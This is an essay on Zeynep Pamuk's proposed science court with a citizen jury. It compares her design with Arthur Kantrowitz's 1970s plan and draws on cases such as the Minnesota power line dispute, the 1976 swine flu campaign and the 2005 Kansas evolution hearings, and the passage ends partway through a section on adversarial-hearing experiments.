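# Zeynep Pamuk's proposal for a science court with a citizen jury

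## Kantrowitz's science court and why Pamuk would change it

A science court is a public hearing in which opposing experts argue a disputed question and cross-examine each other before a panel that gives a verdict. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed one in the United States in the 1960s and 1970s, for cases in which the government had to act while scientists still disagreed. Scientists would have sat on his panel and ruled only on facts. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk has revived the idea with a citizen jury as the panel. Its members, ordinary people chosen at random, would hear evidence, deliberate and vote on a policy to recommend. The government would have to hear the recommendation but could decide otherwise. No court of her design appears to have been held.

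Pamuk is an associate professor at Oxford. Her university staff page, *Zeynep Pamuk*, lists democratic theory and the role of expertise in politics among her interests. She set out her proposal for the court in a chapter of her first book, *Politics and Expertise* (2021). In a short account of the book, *Zeynep Pamuk's "Politics and Expertise"* (2022), she explains that the earlier chapters diagnose the tension between science and democracy and that her own solution begins with the court.

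### The original plan

Kantrowitz was worried about what he called "mixed decisions", which depend partly on new science and partly on politics or morals. Governments often have to make them before scientists agree. They usually relied on scientific advisory committees, which he distrusted. According to *Science Court*, Jurs's (2010) legal history of the science court idea, Kantrowitz's reasons were that the members often came with their minds made up and often did not answer to the public.

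In his 1967 article in the journal *Science*, Kantrowitz proposed separating the scientific part of a mixed decision from the moral and political part, and separating the people who judge from the people who advocate. He also proposed publishing the results so that others could use them and hold the judges to account. In a second article, in 1975, he added cross-examination and called for a group of distinguished people who would devote themselves to scientific judgment.

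Kantrowitz's proposal rests on the separation of facts and values, the view that experts can settle the facts first and leave all value judgments to citizens and politicians. The sociologist Allan Mazur, who came up with a similar court independently and then joined Kantrowitz, recalls an example of this separation in *The Science Court* (1993). The judges might say whether a given dose of radiation could cause a given number of cancers, but not whether that many cancers was acceptable in exchange for electricity, because scientists have "no special wisdom or moral prerogative" on that question.

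In May 1976, *Physics Today*, the magazine of the American Institute of Physics, described how the science court was expected to work. A government body facing conflicting scientific advice would pay for an inquiry. Advocates for the rival views would agree on the wording of the question and select judges, who would be scientists but not experts in the disputed area. Judges and advocates would go through each side's factual claims and narrow them to the essential disagreements. Witnesses would then testify, the advocates would cross-examine them, and the judges would report what they took the facts to be, leaving policy to the government. Suggested cases included nuclear reactor safety, pesticides and the effect of fluorocarbons on the ozone layer.

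By then the Ford administration had set up a task force, chaired by Kantrowitz, on the proposal. Its interim report, which Kantrowitz and Mazur mostly drafted, appeared in *Science* later that year and added some practical details. The court would choose advocates roughly as agencies choose contractors, and the National Science Foundation would pay for a first trial. The final opinion would list uncontested statements, contested statements with the judges' findings, and questions the judges had no basis to decide. Mazur thought the list of uncontested statements was the most important addition, since it would be useful even if no debate followed.

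### Support, and the failure in Minnesota

The plan gained support in 1976. About 250 people came to a meeting on it in Leesburg, Virginia, that September, and the anthropologist Margaret Mead, its best-known critic there, ended up endorsing a trial run. Pamuk counts President Ford and twenty-eight prominent scientific organisations among its supporters, but the scientific leaders endorsed a test of the procedure, which did not commit them to a permanent court. According to Mazur, the leaders of the major scientific societies backed "the experiment", and the newspaper headline that Jurs cites for the number is "28 Leaders Endorse Science Court Test".

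Jimmy Carter had also endorsed the principle before he took office in January 1977. Mazur writes that Carter's White House was not hostile but had other priorities, and the plan for a federal trial faded. Kantrowitz came to blame both sides in Washington, which he thought paid lip service to new procedures but did not want an institution they might find hard to control.

The best remaining chance to hold a science court was a dispute in Minnesota, where two electricity cooperatives were building a high-voltage line from North Dakota across eight counties. Farmers along the route feared for their health and objected to enormous towers in their fields. Governor Rudy Perpich raised the idea of a science court in March 1977, and in July he announced that the Ford Foundation would provide $5,440 to start one. But the state's Supreme Court ruled for the cooperatives in September, and they resumed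 construction in October.

What followed was a series of near misses. Two legislative researchers, Botzek (1978), in *Chronology of Power Line Events*, and Helland (1978), in *Chronology of Power Line Controversy*, give the same sequence:

- On 19 November 1977 representatives of the line's opponents agreed to a science court without insisting that construction stop.
- On 30 November the cooperatives rejected the court and suggested a scientific advisory committee.
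- On 19 December the governor announced that the cooperatives had changed their minds and would take part.
- On 20 December opponents meeting in the town of Lowry decided not to support a court unless construction stopped. The governor told a group of them eight days later that he had no power to stop it.
- On 17 January 1978 the governor's office held a meeting to begin choosing the court's case managers, and, according to Helland, the opponents did not come.

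Tripp (1980), in *Farmers Topple Towers*, gives the opponents' reasons, though her account is partisan because she was one of the protesting farmers. She wrote that the court would have had no legal power, that the farmers would have had to stop protesting while it sat, and that the line would have been built by the time it reported. The dates support her last point, since construction had been under way for three months before anyone tried to pick case managers. But the cooperatives told legislators in January 1978 that they would correct any hazard that came to light, even if that meant dismantling the line. A late finding could therefore still have mattered, provided the farmers trusted that promise.

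Critics took Minnesota as proof that a science court could not work. Kantrowitz replied that nobody had tried one there, which seems right as far as it goes. The episode is evidence about getting two hostile parties to take part, but not about whether scientist judges can rule well on facts, because no judge heard the case. Kantrowitz had told AIP's magazine beforehand that the first case would need two sides that "genuinely seek an opportunity to be heard", and by the end of 1977 the farmers wanted a halt to construction more than they wanted a hearing. Kantrowitz said the idea had brought better results elsewhere. According to him, the prospect of a science court had brought the parties together over routine breast x-rays for women under 50, and the professional societies then changed their advice. He also said that the federal energy agency had used the procedure to compare fusion reactor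 designs.

### The objections of the 1970s

Much of the criticism concerned authority. The biologist Barry Commoner called the plan "a very serious attempt to reintroduce authoritarianism in science", and others asked how a little-known scientist could ever challenge a supreme court of science. The name "science court", which came from the journalist Daniel Greenberg, made this worse; Kantrowitz preferred "Institution for Scientific Judgment". The task force's format partly answered the critics, since judges could write "no finding" instead of pretending to be certain. Critics also worried that readers would skip any caveats, which the format did not address.

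Other critics doubted that suitable judges existed. Richard Talbott argued that anyone competent to follow the technical dispute would already hold firm views on it. Kantrowitz's answer was to take judges from a neighbouring discipline, who would know enough to follow the argument and have less of a stake in it.

Abraham Sofaer, a law professor, objected to the adversarial hearing itself, in which each side makes its own case and attacks the other's. He thought it "peculiarly ill-suited" to finding the truth because it puts fairness and due process ahead of accuracy. Kantrowitz saw the contest as the main safeguard, because a hearing in which each side had questioned the other would be harder to dismiss as the voice of the establishment than one more expert panel. Pamuk keeps the adversarial hearing, so Sofaer's objection also applies to her court.

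The most important objection for Pamuk's revision came from two physicists, Earl Callen and Barry Casper. Callen doubted that anyone could separate the facts from the other issues so easily. Casper argued that the choice of significant questions generally depends on political and value judgments. He added that even if the separation were possible, it would be undesirable, because the facts only become important in light of the other considerations. Kantrowitz expected that a court that avoided value judgments would win wide acceptance, but this does not answer Casper's objection that the court could not avoid them.

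### Pamuk's argument

Pamuk agrees with Kantrowitz that experts should air their disagreements in public. Her main example in *What Happens When the Scientists Disagree?* is the swine flu campaign of 1976, the year of his task force. That January, swine flu broke out among army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and one soldier died. The Center for Disease Control (CDC) at first recommended producing a vaccine but not giving it to people. Its director, who wanted mass immunisation, polled the advisory committee by telephone to make sure that its members would not oppose him, and President Ford quickly accepted the plan. By the end of the year 40 million Americans had received the vaccine, at a cost of $135 million. The pandemic never came, and doctors linked the vaccine to a higher risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves. A later inquiry concluded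 that the scientists had been overconfident and that the committee had suppressed dissent for the sake of consensus.

This is a good argument for an adversarial hearing, but it gives less reason to prefer Pamuk's court to Kantrowitz's, since his scientist judges would also have heard the doubters inside the CDC. To justify the citizen jury, Pamuk must also argue that a science court shouldn't be asked to rule on facts alone.

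Her argument for that claim starts from the premise that research is usually uncertain and incomplete when a government needs an answer, so someone has to decide what the evidence is good enough to support.

That decision depends on which errors matter most. Philosophers of science call this the problem of inductive risk, and the swine flu case illustrates it. Suppose an adviser must say whether a pandemic is "likely" based on one cluster of cases. If she says yes and is wrong, millions of people take a vaccine they did not need, and some fall ill from it. If she says no and is wrong, people who could have been protected die of influenza. How much evidence she should demand before saying yes depends on how bad she thinks each outcome is, and she cannot learn that from virology.

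The public then hears "a pandemic is likely" but not how the adviser weighed the two mistakes. Pamuk's doctoral dissertation, *Examining the Experts* (2017), draws on this kind of philosophy to argue that experts' values, assumptions and purposes shape the knowledge they produce. If so, a court that rules on facts alone will present some of its experts' choices as facts, and citizens will not know that anyone made a choice. Pamuk concludes that the court should consider the facts and values of a policy question together. In an Undark interview, *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts*, she says it is impossible to debate the science apart from the context in which people will use it.

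A standard reply to the argument from inductive risk is that the adviser could report a probability of, say, one in ten instead of saying "likely", and let politicians decide whether that is high enough to act on. This helps a good deal when the probability is easy to estimate, but with Fort Dix it was not. Somebody had to decide how far to use the 1918 pandemic as a guide and how much to infer from one death, and those decisions raise the same question about errors as the decision to say "likely".

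Pamuk accepts that there is a meaningful difference between facts and values, though she could easily be read as denying it. She criticises the Great Barrington Declaration, a 2020 statement by dissenting scientists against strict Covid lockdowns, for mixing claims about the harm of lockdowns with views about which groups should bear it. A different ethical view, she writes, "cannot constitute scientific fact". That criticism only makes sense if people can tell facts and values apart once someone points them out. Her position is better understood as a claim about procedure, that values come to light when opponents argue about what to do and stay hidden if a court forbids that argument.

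### The best defence of a separate factual stage

Mazur replies that in the trials he and Kantrowitz ran at universities, they "never had a serious problem" separating questions of fact from questions of policy. His own trial, at Syracuse, was again about power lines. Robert Becker and Andrew Marino, two scientists who believed that the lines' electromagnetic fields were a hazard, gave him a list of their factual claims. Their opponents replied that the claims were vague and untestable. Becker and Marino revised the list, and the opponents found it much improved. Mazur stopped there, satisfied that the factual issues could be separated from policy. Kantrowitz held hearings at Berkeley and Dartmouth on the chemical leak at Love Canal, New York, and on the "Star Wars" missile defence system.

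Mazur concedes that values are present in all human discourse. He wanted to remove only the blatant kind, where people who favour a policy come up with facts to suit it. He thought values could harmlessly remain in the findings if all the contending groups shared them or if they were too subtle to affect a practical decision. He thought anyone could ask "Did the chemicals that leaked from Love Canal cause morbidity in the neighboring population?" regardless of what they wanted done about the chemical industry.

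The trials support part of this. Opponents who had never compared their positions point by point found that they disagreed about less than they had thought, and some disputes were resolved when one side reworded a claim. This is more than the critics of the 1970s expected. But the trials were small, the court's own advocates ran them, and the Syracuse exercise ended before any judge had to rule.

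Mazur's other findings pose a problem for a court that rules on facts. The claims still in dispute at the end were always ones that nobody could settle with existing knowledge, usually for lack of data. Mazur concluded that a panel of judges would keep ruling that the question could not be answered, so the court could do without judges and become a kind of mediation. That would give a government a list of agreed facts and a list of open questions, but no help with the open questions. The government would still have to act, and how it should act depends on which mistake it would rather risk. Pamuk wants citizens involved at this point.

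His exemption for shared values is also too broad, because it covers values shared by the contending groups, which may not include everyone the decision affects. On his Love Canal question, experts on both sides might agree to say "cause" only when the statistics leave very little room for chance. That standard is normal in research, and it treats a false alarm as worse than a missed hazard. Families living beside the leak might well weigh those errors the other way, but the difference would not come up in the hearing, since neither side would have a reason to attack the standard.

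So the separate factual stage seems useful as preparation but weak as a verdict. A court could have the opposing experts draw up Mazur's two lists before a citizen jury considers the policy. This might have a drawback, because experts arguing for a policy have less reason to concede a fact than experts who are only comparing claims.

### What Pamuk changes

Pamuk's second objection is that the original court was elitist because only scientists took part. Her court would have a citizen jury, which is a kind of minipublic, a small, roughly representative group of citizens brought together to deliberate on a public question. The jurors would hear the experts for each side question each other, deliberate without them, and choose one of the two positions. She has the jurors judge the experts rather than debate them because lay people are at a disadvantage when they argue directly with scientists.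 Citizens would also bring the cases, by petition. She has in mind questions such as whether to adopt a strict lockdown or keep schools open, which Kantrowitz would have sent back as matters of policy.

Pamuk has also argued for public control over which research gets funded, a decision made long before any dispute would reach a science court. In *How to Save Science*, a 2026 essay for *Boston Review*, she calls the funding of science "a fundamentally political power" and asks for citizens to have more say over its direction. She does not think the Trump administration's plan for political review of grants would achieve this, since it would replace unaccountable scientists with unaccountable presidential appointees.

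| | Kantrowitz's court | Pamuk's court |
|---|---|---|
| Question | A disputed scientific fact that bears on a policy | A policy question with a scientific component |
| Judges | Scientists from outside the disputed field | A citizen jury chosen at random |
| Verdict | A published report on the facts, advisory to the government | A recommendation for one of two policies, also advisory |
| Purpose | To give policymakers an objective account of the science | To let citizens examine expert claims and the values in them |

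## Bringing a case and choosing the two sides

In a 2021 podcast interview, Democracy Paradox's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Role of Science and Expertise in a Democracy*, Pamuk says that citizen groups would set the science court's agenda by collecting signatures to bring cases. The political scientist Maria Hedlund, who reviewed Pamuk's book in Swedish in 2024, mentions a required number of signatures but gives no figure. The petitioners who bring a case would then argue one side of it.

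### The petition

In an ordinary citizen jury, the sponsor sets the question. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) advises sponsors to choose a question or draw up a series of options, and to select about eight to twelve people. Letting the sponsor set the question is practical because a government agency that sponsors a jury usually has a decision to make, so it gets the answer when it can use it.

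Pamuk prefers petitions because whoever frames a question gains influence. Levie (2024) reports in *Zeynep Pamuk on Politics and Expertise* that she drew on research about citizens' conventions and wants citizens to have more power over the agenda so that experts do not frame the debate too much. An example she gave Undark suggests another reason. Under Obama, the US government halted some research on lethal pathogens. It lifted the halt three years later, and she found hardly any record of why. A government that does not explain such a decision is unlikely to put it to a jury, but a petition could force a hearing.

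The drawback of having citizens bring cases by petition is that it takes time. In the swine flu case, the CDC director wanted everyone immunised within three months. In 2020, American officials reversed their advice on masks in about two months, and Pamuk told Undark that a science court would have helped there. Citizens probably could not have collected signatures, built a case and held a hearing that quickly. A court meant for emergencies would probably have to accept cases from legislators as well, perhaps from a minority of them so that the government could not block a hearing.

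People who already have an organisation are best placed to collect thousands of signatures. Alexander Stern raises this problem in "Judging the Science", his 2022 review of Pamuk's book in *Issues in Science and Technology*. He expects political organisations and interest groups to bring many of the petitions or back the people who do, and he worries that the "most engaged and extreme actors" could hijack the procedure. He thinks Pamuk would see much of this as a benefit, since groups that hide political motives behind science would have to face opposing experts in public.

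That reply is fair about the hearing, but it does not address which cases reach the court. A chemical company that petitions for a weaker pesticide rule would have to defend its evidence. But a court can hear only so many cases, and the company's case might take the place of one that nobody had the money to bring.

Even without organised interests, petitions may favour affluent and educated people. They tend to have more free time and useful contacts, and they may find it easier to turn a grievance into a question with a scientific part. Choosing the jury at random does not correct this, because jurors can only answer the question they are given. Public money for the petitioners' case does not correct it either if it arrives after they have collected the signatures. Pamuk's plan could be extended to require fewer signatures and have a separate, randomly chosen panel decide which petitions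 to hear, so that money could help get a petition considered but could not buy it a hearing.

Petitioners who lose might also try again. Pamuk told Democracy Paradox that dramatically different evidence would probably require a new hearing, and that she could see the court holding another if an issue remained highly charged. The second ground seems risky because a well-funded group that loses can keep an issue charged for years, so requiring new evidence would be safer.

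### Wording the question

Pamuk writes in her book that the court would hear "policy questions with a significant component of scientific knowledge" (quoted in a 2022 review by the legal scholar Mikołaj Szafrański). Ideally, these would be yes-or-no questions. Besides lockdowns, her examples include whether to reintroduce wolves to Yellowstone National Park and whether to legalise transplanting animal organs into people.

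Kantrowitz would have separated out the factual part of such a question for his court and sent the rest back. The Scientist's *Contemplating a Science Court* applied his approach to the Reagan administration's planned missile shield. His judges might have ruled on whether a shield was technically feasible and what it would cost compared with other technical ways to achieve the same ends, but not on whether to deploy it.

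A factual question makes it clear what the verdict is about. If a citizen jury votes against a missile shield, some jurors may think it wouldn't work and others may think it would work and provoke an arms race, and no one can tell from the vote alone how many held each view. But a factual question also depends on policy, because someone has to decide what the shield is for before anyone can compare it with the alternatives.

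Asking a policy question also helps Pamuk answer the objection that her jurors would be voting on scientific truth. According to Hedlund, she replies that they would decide whether the evidence on either side is good enough to act on, and leave the theoretical controversy to scientists. This reply works only if the question is worded as one about policy, such as whether schools should require masks. Jurors asked whether masks prevent infection would be voting on a scientific claim.

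Accounts of the plan differ on how many policies the jury could choose from. Pamuk told Undark that there would be "two clear sides", but Stern and Hedlund both give the example of choosing climate policy A, B or C to meet an emissions target by a certain year. Because both reviewers report this example, it is unlikely to be one reviewer's mistake. Pamuk most likely treats two sides as the normal case and allows exceptions, since Levie writes that the question will "usually" have a yes-or-no answer.

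Three options would complicate her procedure. The court's staff are supposed to argue the position opposite to the petitioners', but policy A has no single opposite when B and C are both available. Voting would also be harder. Suppose four of twelve jurors rank the policies A, B, C, another four B, C, A, and the last four C, A, B. Then eight jurors prefer A to B, eight prefer B to C, and eight prefer C to A. Whichever policy wins, eight jurors would have preferred the same alternative. If the court held a vote between two policies and then between the winner and the third, the order of the votes would decide the result.

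If the court considers only two options, someone has to choose which two. In a yes-or-no vote on a strict lockdown, people who want a milder lockdown have to vote with people who want none. If the choice is between a strict lockdown and a milder one, people who want none have nothing to vote for. Two sides still seem better for most cases, because each has a reason to attack everything the other claims. The court could limit the petitioners' control over the framing by letting them name their own policy and the other side name the alternative.

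### The Kansas evolution hearings

Pamuk also assumes that scientists disagree about the matter. Of her conditions, this one would have mattered most in Kansas in 2005, when the state's Board of Education held hearings on evolution.

The dispute was over the standards for teaching science to the state's 450,000 students. Religious conservatives had won six of the ten seats on the board. On 9 February its chairman, Steve Abrams, proposed that a subcommittee hold hearings on "the areas of disagreement", according to the TalkOrigins Archive's *Kansas Evolution Hearings*. The idea came from John Calvert, according to the board's minutes, cited in NCSE's *Biologists snub 'kangaroo court' for Darwin*. Calvert was the managing director of the Intelligent Design Network, which promoted the view that life originated from a master plan. He also assembled the witnesses who would criticise evolution.

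In April a consultant for the state's education department asked the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) for speakers. Its chief executive, Leshner (2005), declined. He wrote that the hearing's structure suggested that the theory of evolution "may be debated" and implied that scientific conclusions rest on expert opinion instead of data. Scientists might debate the details of how evolution works, he added, but not whether it takes place. Physics Today's *Scientists boycott Kansas antievolution hearings* (2005) reported that the AAAS and a local group, Kansas Citizens for Science, led a boycott on these grounds. Calvert complained that the boycott "seeks to subvert the information-gathering process".

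The hearings went ahead in May without mainstream scientists as witnesses. In November the board adopted standards that presented evolution as a theory in dispute, and in 2007 it voted six to four to reverse them.

Most of Pamuk's rules would not have kept this case out. Calvert's group, which the chairman listened to and which had more than twenty witnesses to invite, could probably have collected enough signatures. The rule that a case must raise a policy question would not have kept it out either, since "Should the science standards include more criticism of evolution?" is a policy question with a scientific part and a yes-or-no answer. One critic complained in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Scientists* that the board had picked the judge and jury, adding, "In fact, it is them." A citizen jury would have made the hearing fairer but would not have prevented it.

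The requirement of scientific disagreement is the only one that would have kept the case out, and only if someone independent of the board had applied it. Abrams had presented his hearings as being about disagreement, and Calvert's witnesses included university professors of biochemistry, so a rule that required only two scientists with opposing views would have let the case in. A better test is whether specialists in the field treat the question as open in their own research.

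Pamuk's advice to dissenters suggests a further test. In her essay on scientific disagreement, she writes that dissenting science must submit to the same scrutiny as the best mainstream science. Her example is a study from early in the pandemic, in which John Ioannidis and colleagues tested people in one Californian county for antibodies and concluded that Covid was about as deadly as influenza. Other scientists found the study sloppy and probably wrong, and Pamuk criticises Ioannidis for using it to lobby against lockdowns before peer review. A court could refuse to hear petitions that depend on unreviewed studies. But it should not demand a published study from every petitioner, because some good objections, like those of the doubters inside the CDC in 1976, are simply that the evidence is too thin.

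The Kansas boycott is also relevant to the objection that a hearing may give standing to a view without evidence. Levie worries that the court could "lend legitimacy to extreme views". According to Stern, the court's procedures would not give just any crank a hearing, and where unreasonable views are already widespread, the public would benefit from watching experts refute them. Without respectable places to do this, Pamuk writes, "even more people may begin to find these views credible".

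These replies lead to opposite conclusions about Kansas. Doubts about evolution were popular there, so the argument for public refutation favours a hearing, but the requirement of scientific disagreement rules one out. The requirement seems the better guide, because public refutation only works if good scientists are willing to take part, and in Kansas they stayed away, thinking that attending would concede the point.

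Pamuk told Undark that when scientists disagree openly, people can also see where the disagreement stops. They would notice, for example, that no scientists were calling vaccines ineffective. Open disagreement does this less well when each side has its own team, because jurors see two teams even if most specialists are on one side. The court could reduce this problem by telling jurors at the start how specialist opinion is split.

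### Building the two sides

Stern gives the fullest account of how the two sides prepare once the court has accepted a case. The petitioners would recruit scientists and other experts for their side, using some public money and probably with support from interest groups or charities. The court's own government-paid staff would take the opposite position and recruit experts for it.

In interviews, Pamuk describes this stage more loosely, saying that the court invites scientists from both sides to defend their own views. The difference could change what the jury hears. An epidemiologist may believe that a lockdown would save many lives and still oppose it because of the harm to children. If the court invites her to give her own view, she can say both. But a side that opposes the lockdown would rather recruit someone who disputes the number of lives saved.

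The public money meets a demand that Minnesota farmers made in the 1970s for funds to develop their case and call their own experts. Hedlund notes that Pamuk's version is closer to what they asked for than Kantrowitz's was. But public funding doesn't make the sides equal. A large company could add its own money and outspend the staff, while a group of villagers might face a staff with far more experience of hearings. Equal budgets would help, as would requiring each side to disclose who pays its experts.

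Having the staff build one side guarantees that every petition has an opponent. If a company petitions to lift a safety rule whose benefits are spread thinly over millions of people, nobody may organise to defend the rule. The alternatives are to let opponents volunteer, which fails in this case, or to hire advocates by competition, as Kantrowitz's task force planned.

Stern expects people to accuse the staff of bias in choosing experts and setting the procedure. The accusation would have some basis, since the same office would run the hearing and try to win it. When petitioners challenged a government policy, government employees would also be defending it. The obvious remedy is to put the advocates in a separate office with no say over the procedure.

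Jurors may not mind advocates who argue a side because it is their job. Since 2018 Ellad Tadmor, an engineering professor at the University of Minnesota, has taught a course in which students research a question and argue opposing sides before a jury of local volunteers. In Gavi's *Could 'Science Courts' help build public trust?*, one juror from a 2019 trial on nuclear power said he trusted the information because he saw the students as impartial. This is thin evidence, since the article gives no statistics on how jurors reacted, and students have less at stake than a permanent staff would.

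A boycott would be harder to deal with. The staff could not make scientists testify, and a hearing with only one side present would be worse than none. But if the court cancelled every case that experts refused to join, experts could veto any petition they disliked. The officials who ran the swine flu campaign might well have used that veto. The court would need to judge the reason for a boycott by asking again whether specialists treat the question as open. If they do, it would need to look for witnesses in other institutions or countries.

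### Assumptions that both sides share

Even two well-funded sides will expose only what one of them has a reason to attack, so the jury may never hear about an assumption that all the experts share.

Pamuk told Democracy Paradox about a case of this kind. After radioactive fallout reached Cumbria in the north of England, scientists told sheep farmers that the effects would pass in about three weeks. The prediction failed because the scientists had assumed the wrong type of soil. The farmers could not have named the soil, but they could see that the forecast was wrong. Two teams of experts might have argued at length about radiation without mentioning soil. This is a good reason to let petitioners build a side, provided they can also testify about what they have seen.

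Recruiting experts from different disciplines is another way to expose shared assumptions. Levie reports that Pamuk contrasts public health epidemiologists with clinical ones. Those in public health accept many kinds of evidence and are more willing to risk a false alarm, because they want to act before a disease spreads. Clinical epidemiologists insist on randomised experiments and worry more about mistaken treatment. Imperial College London's model predicted 500,000 British deaths from Covid without any intervention or change in behaviour. It could support a lockdown by the public health standard but not by the clinical one, because it relied on ad hoc assumptions. If both sides recruited only public health modellers, they might dispute the predicted number of deaths without ever debating which standard of evidence to apply.

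Some gaps in the evidence would remain whichever witnesses were chosen, because nobody has done the research. In the dispute over genetically modified crops, many laboratory studies found no harm to human cells. Opponents often worried about other things, such as local ecosystems, food security and farmers' dependence on the companies that sell the seeds. Pamuk says that researchers rarely studied these effects, since the work would have been slow and expensive and the companies had little incentive to pay for it. Petitioners with those worries would have had few studies to support a reasonable case.

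Her longer-term answer is public control over research funding, with citizens setting priorities among issues but not judging individual grants. Levie points out that this leaves a gap, because a growing share of research is privately funded. Pamuk herself warns, in her contribution to the exchange *Beyond Populism and Technocracy* (Moore, Invernizzi-Accetti and colleagues, 2020), that money can distort competition in the production of knowledge. But public priorities do not bind a company's laboratory, and new studies would take years. In the meantime, the court could let petitioners show which studies nobody has done, so that jurors do not mistake a lack of research for evidence of safety.

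## The hearing, the citizen jury and the verdict

Each side's experts argue for its policy at a public hearing and cross-examine the other side's experts. Pamuk told Democracy Paradox that the jurors would also question the experts, then deliberate among themselves and vote. In her essay on scientific disagreement, she says the jurors would test what the experts' views imply against their own values and priorities. In a case about closing schools, for instance, a juror might accept that closures would slow an epidemic but still vote against them because of the lost teaching.

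### Why the experts question each other

Other designs bring citizens and scientists together more directly. Kurtulmuş's *The Democratization of Science* describes the philosopher Philip Kitcher's proposal that scientists tutor a representative sample of citizens, who then deliberate. Tutoring explains settled science efficiently, but when the science is in dispute, the citizens depend on their tutors to tell them so.

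Pamuk's dissertation, *Examining the Experts*, presents the court as a way around unequal authority as well as unequal knowledge. A citizen with a good objection to a professor's claim may drop it because of the professor's status. An opposing expert is less likely to give way, and the jurors can watch how the professor answers. A moderator could make sure every citizen gets to speak, but she would struggle to spot a doubtful assumption in an epidemic model unless she knew the field. If she did know it, her choice of questions could steer the jury.

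An English murder trial shows how much depends on who does the questioning. In *Redesigning the Science Court*, Sevier (2014) describes the trial of Sally Clark, a lawyer accused of killing her two baby sons. Roy Meadow, a paediatrician, testified that the odds of two cot deaths in one household were 1 in 73 million. He had calculated this by squaring the odds of one such death, 1 in 8,543.

That calculation is right only if the two deaths are independent. Otherwise, the correct figure is the chance of a first death multiplied by the chance of a second in a family that has already had one. Shared genes or surroundings could make a second death much more likely. If its chance were 1 in 100, for example, the chance of both deaths would be about 1 in 850,000. The jury convicted Clark, and she spent more than three years in prison before a court overturned the conviction. The lawyers, the trial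 judge and several appeal judges had all missed the mistake.

In Pamuk's court, a statistician could have asked Meadow why he treated the deaths as independent. This is a good reason to let experts do the cross-examining, but the method works only if a side has recruited the right expert, since a second paediatrician might have missed the error too.

### Choosing the jurors

The court would draw its jurors at random from the area the policy affects, whether local or national. Stern, in his review for Issues in Science and Technology, asks how such a jury would represent a sufficiently diverse range of interests. A larger jury would be more likely to reflect majority opinion. Suppose that 40 per cent of the public favours a lockdown and that jurors vote as they would have before the hearing. A random jury of twelve would then have about a 16 per cent chance of a majority for the lockdown,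 while a jury of a hundred would have less than a 2 per cent chance. A hundred people cannot easily hold one conversation, so a large jury would have to deliberate in small groups and pool its votes.

Random selection also works less well if many people decline to serve, because those who accept may have more free time or stronger views. The court could invite far more people than it needs and then choose among the volunteers so that the jury matches the public in age, education and region.

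Stern also points out that many jurors would arrive with preconceptions, whereas a trial jury is ideally free of bias. Pamuk accepts this and told Undark that jurors would "bring their own political beliefs", which makes sense when the question is what the government should do. A juror who has already decided what the evidence shows is a more serious problem. Letting staff or advocates screen out such people would give the screeners influence over the verdict. It would be safer to poll the jurors privately before and after the hearing and publish the totals, to show whether the evidence had changed any minds.

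### Whether jurors can follow the science

When Undark suggested that people who cannot tell a virus from a bacterium are poorly equipped to judge plans for fighting disease, Pamuk agreed completely. She said better scientific literacy would be critical to the court's success, although jurors would not need a PhD. This is a large concession because improving a whole population's grasp of science could take decades.

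According to Stern, Pamuk also replies more directly in her book, using research on jury trials and minipublics to argue that ordinary citizens routinely cope with complex decisions. Kurtulmuş adds cases in which lay people mastered difficult science. AIDS patients and activists improved research on the disease, and residents of Woburn, Massachusetts, discovered a cluster of leukaemia cases and traced its cause. These cases show that people without scientific training can learn a great deal, but they are weak evidence of how well jurors would do. As Kurtulmuş acknowledges, they are exceptional. The people involved had a strong personal stake, and many had years to learn, while a randomly chosen juror may have neither.

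Research on trials gives mixed support for a citizen jury. Sevier reviews studies suggesting that complex scientific evidence can overload jurors and weaken their understanding. The law professor Valerie Hans recommends giving jurors tutorials and letting them take notes, ask questions and discuss the case as it goes along. Pamuk's court could easily adopt all of these measures. Besides assessing evidence, her jurors would have to weigh the interests of different groups, and Kurtulmuş argues that bodies that include citizens are likely to do this better than those that exclude them.

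A tutorial gives influence to whoever writes it, so both sides should have to approve it. Ellad Tadmor's course at the University of Minnesota has a similar safeguard. According to the university's *Science Court Mission*, one team of students vets a common set of facts, and another uses those facts to argue both sides of the case. A third team reports on the preparations, the trial and the verdict. Besides nuclear power, Gavi lists students' access to technology and mandatory civil service among the course's topics.

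The course shows that a jury can start from agreed facts and still hear a debate over policy. This gives some support to having the opposing experts draw up Mazur's lists first, though students have a whole semester to do it and nothing to lose by conceding a fact. The university's description doesn't include jury sizes, verdicts or any measure of what the jurors understood.

Citizen juries without this courtroom format have also considered technical subjects. Environmental Health News' *Debating science in a court setting may boost public trust* mentions a Wellcome Trust-funded jury on genome editing, but gives no numbers or findings. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (2026) describes a jury of Brussels residents who considered an AI system for distributing electricity during brownouts. The organisers used speculative fiction and generative AI tools to help them deliberate. Both juries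 are evidence that citizens will take part in such discussions, but not that watching experts cross-examine each other helps them decide better.

### Open disagreement and public trust

Even if the jurors follow the argument, it may convince the public that scientists know nothing. Pamuk told Undark that this is a real risk but that false certainty does more damage. Her main example is the advice on masks in 2020. Anthony Fauci, the Surgeon General and the White House adviser Deborah Birx told Americans at first that masks did not help. Scientists were debating the evidence among themselves, but the public did not hear the other side. When officials reversed the advice in April, she says, many people did not trust the new advice.

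Pamuk thinks an open debate would have made the reversal easier, because some people would have worn masks from the start and everyone would have known that the advice might change. This is plausible, but the example shows the harm of hiding disagreement rather than the benefit of a court. Officials could have said that the evidence was uncertain without holding a hearing.

Pamuk has another proposal, which would have been quicker. Levie reports that she wants scientific advisory committees to publish minority opinions alongside the majority's, as the US Supreme Court does. She also gives an example of open argument that went fairly well. The CDC's vaccine advisers, who broadcast their meetings on YouTube, at first proposed vaccinating essential workers before the elderly. Critics objected that more people would die. According to Pamuk, a committee in Boston then used the CDC's data to make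 its own recommendations, with church leaders and teachers' unions taking part. People who disagreed with the priorities still relied on the data.

Most people will never read a published minority opinion or the majority opinion it disputes, but they might trust a science court's jury of people like themselves who had heard both sides. Kurtulmuş cites research suggesting that minipublics can serve as "trusted information proxies" in this way. Whether Pamuk's jury would do so depends partly on whether people trust the adversarial hearing.

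### Experiments on an adversarial hearing

Sevier's four experiments are the closest test of this part of Pamuk's proposal, but his "New Science Court" would hear lawsuits. The court would appoint an independent expert from a vetted pool, and lawyers for both parties would cross-examine that expert. A jury would decide the case under a judge who understood scientific methods.

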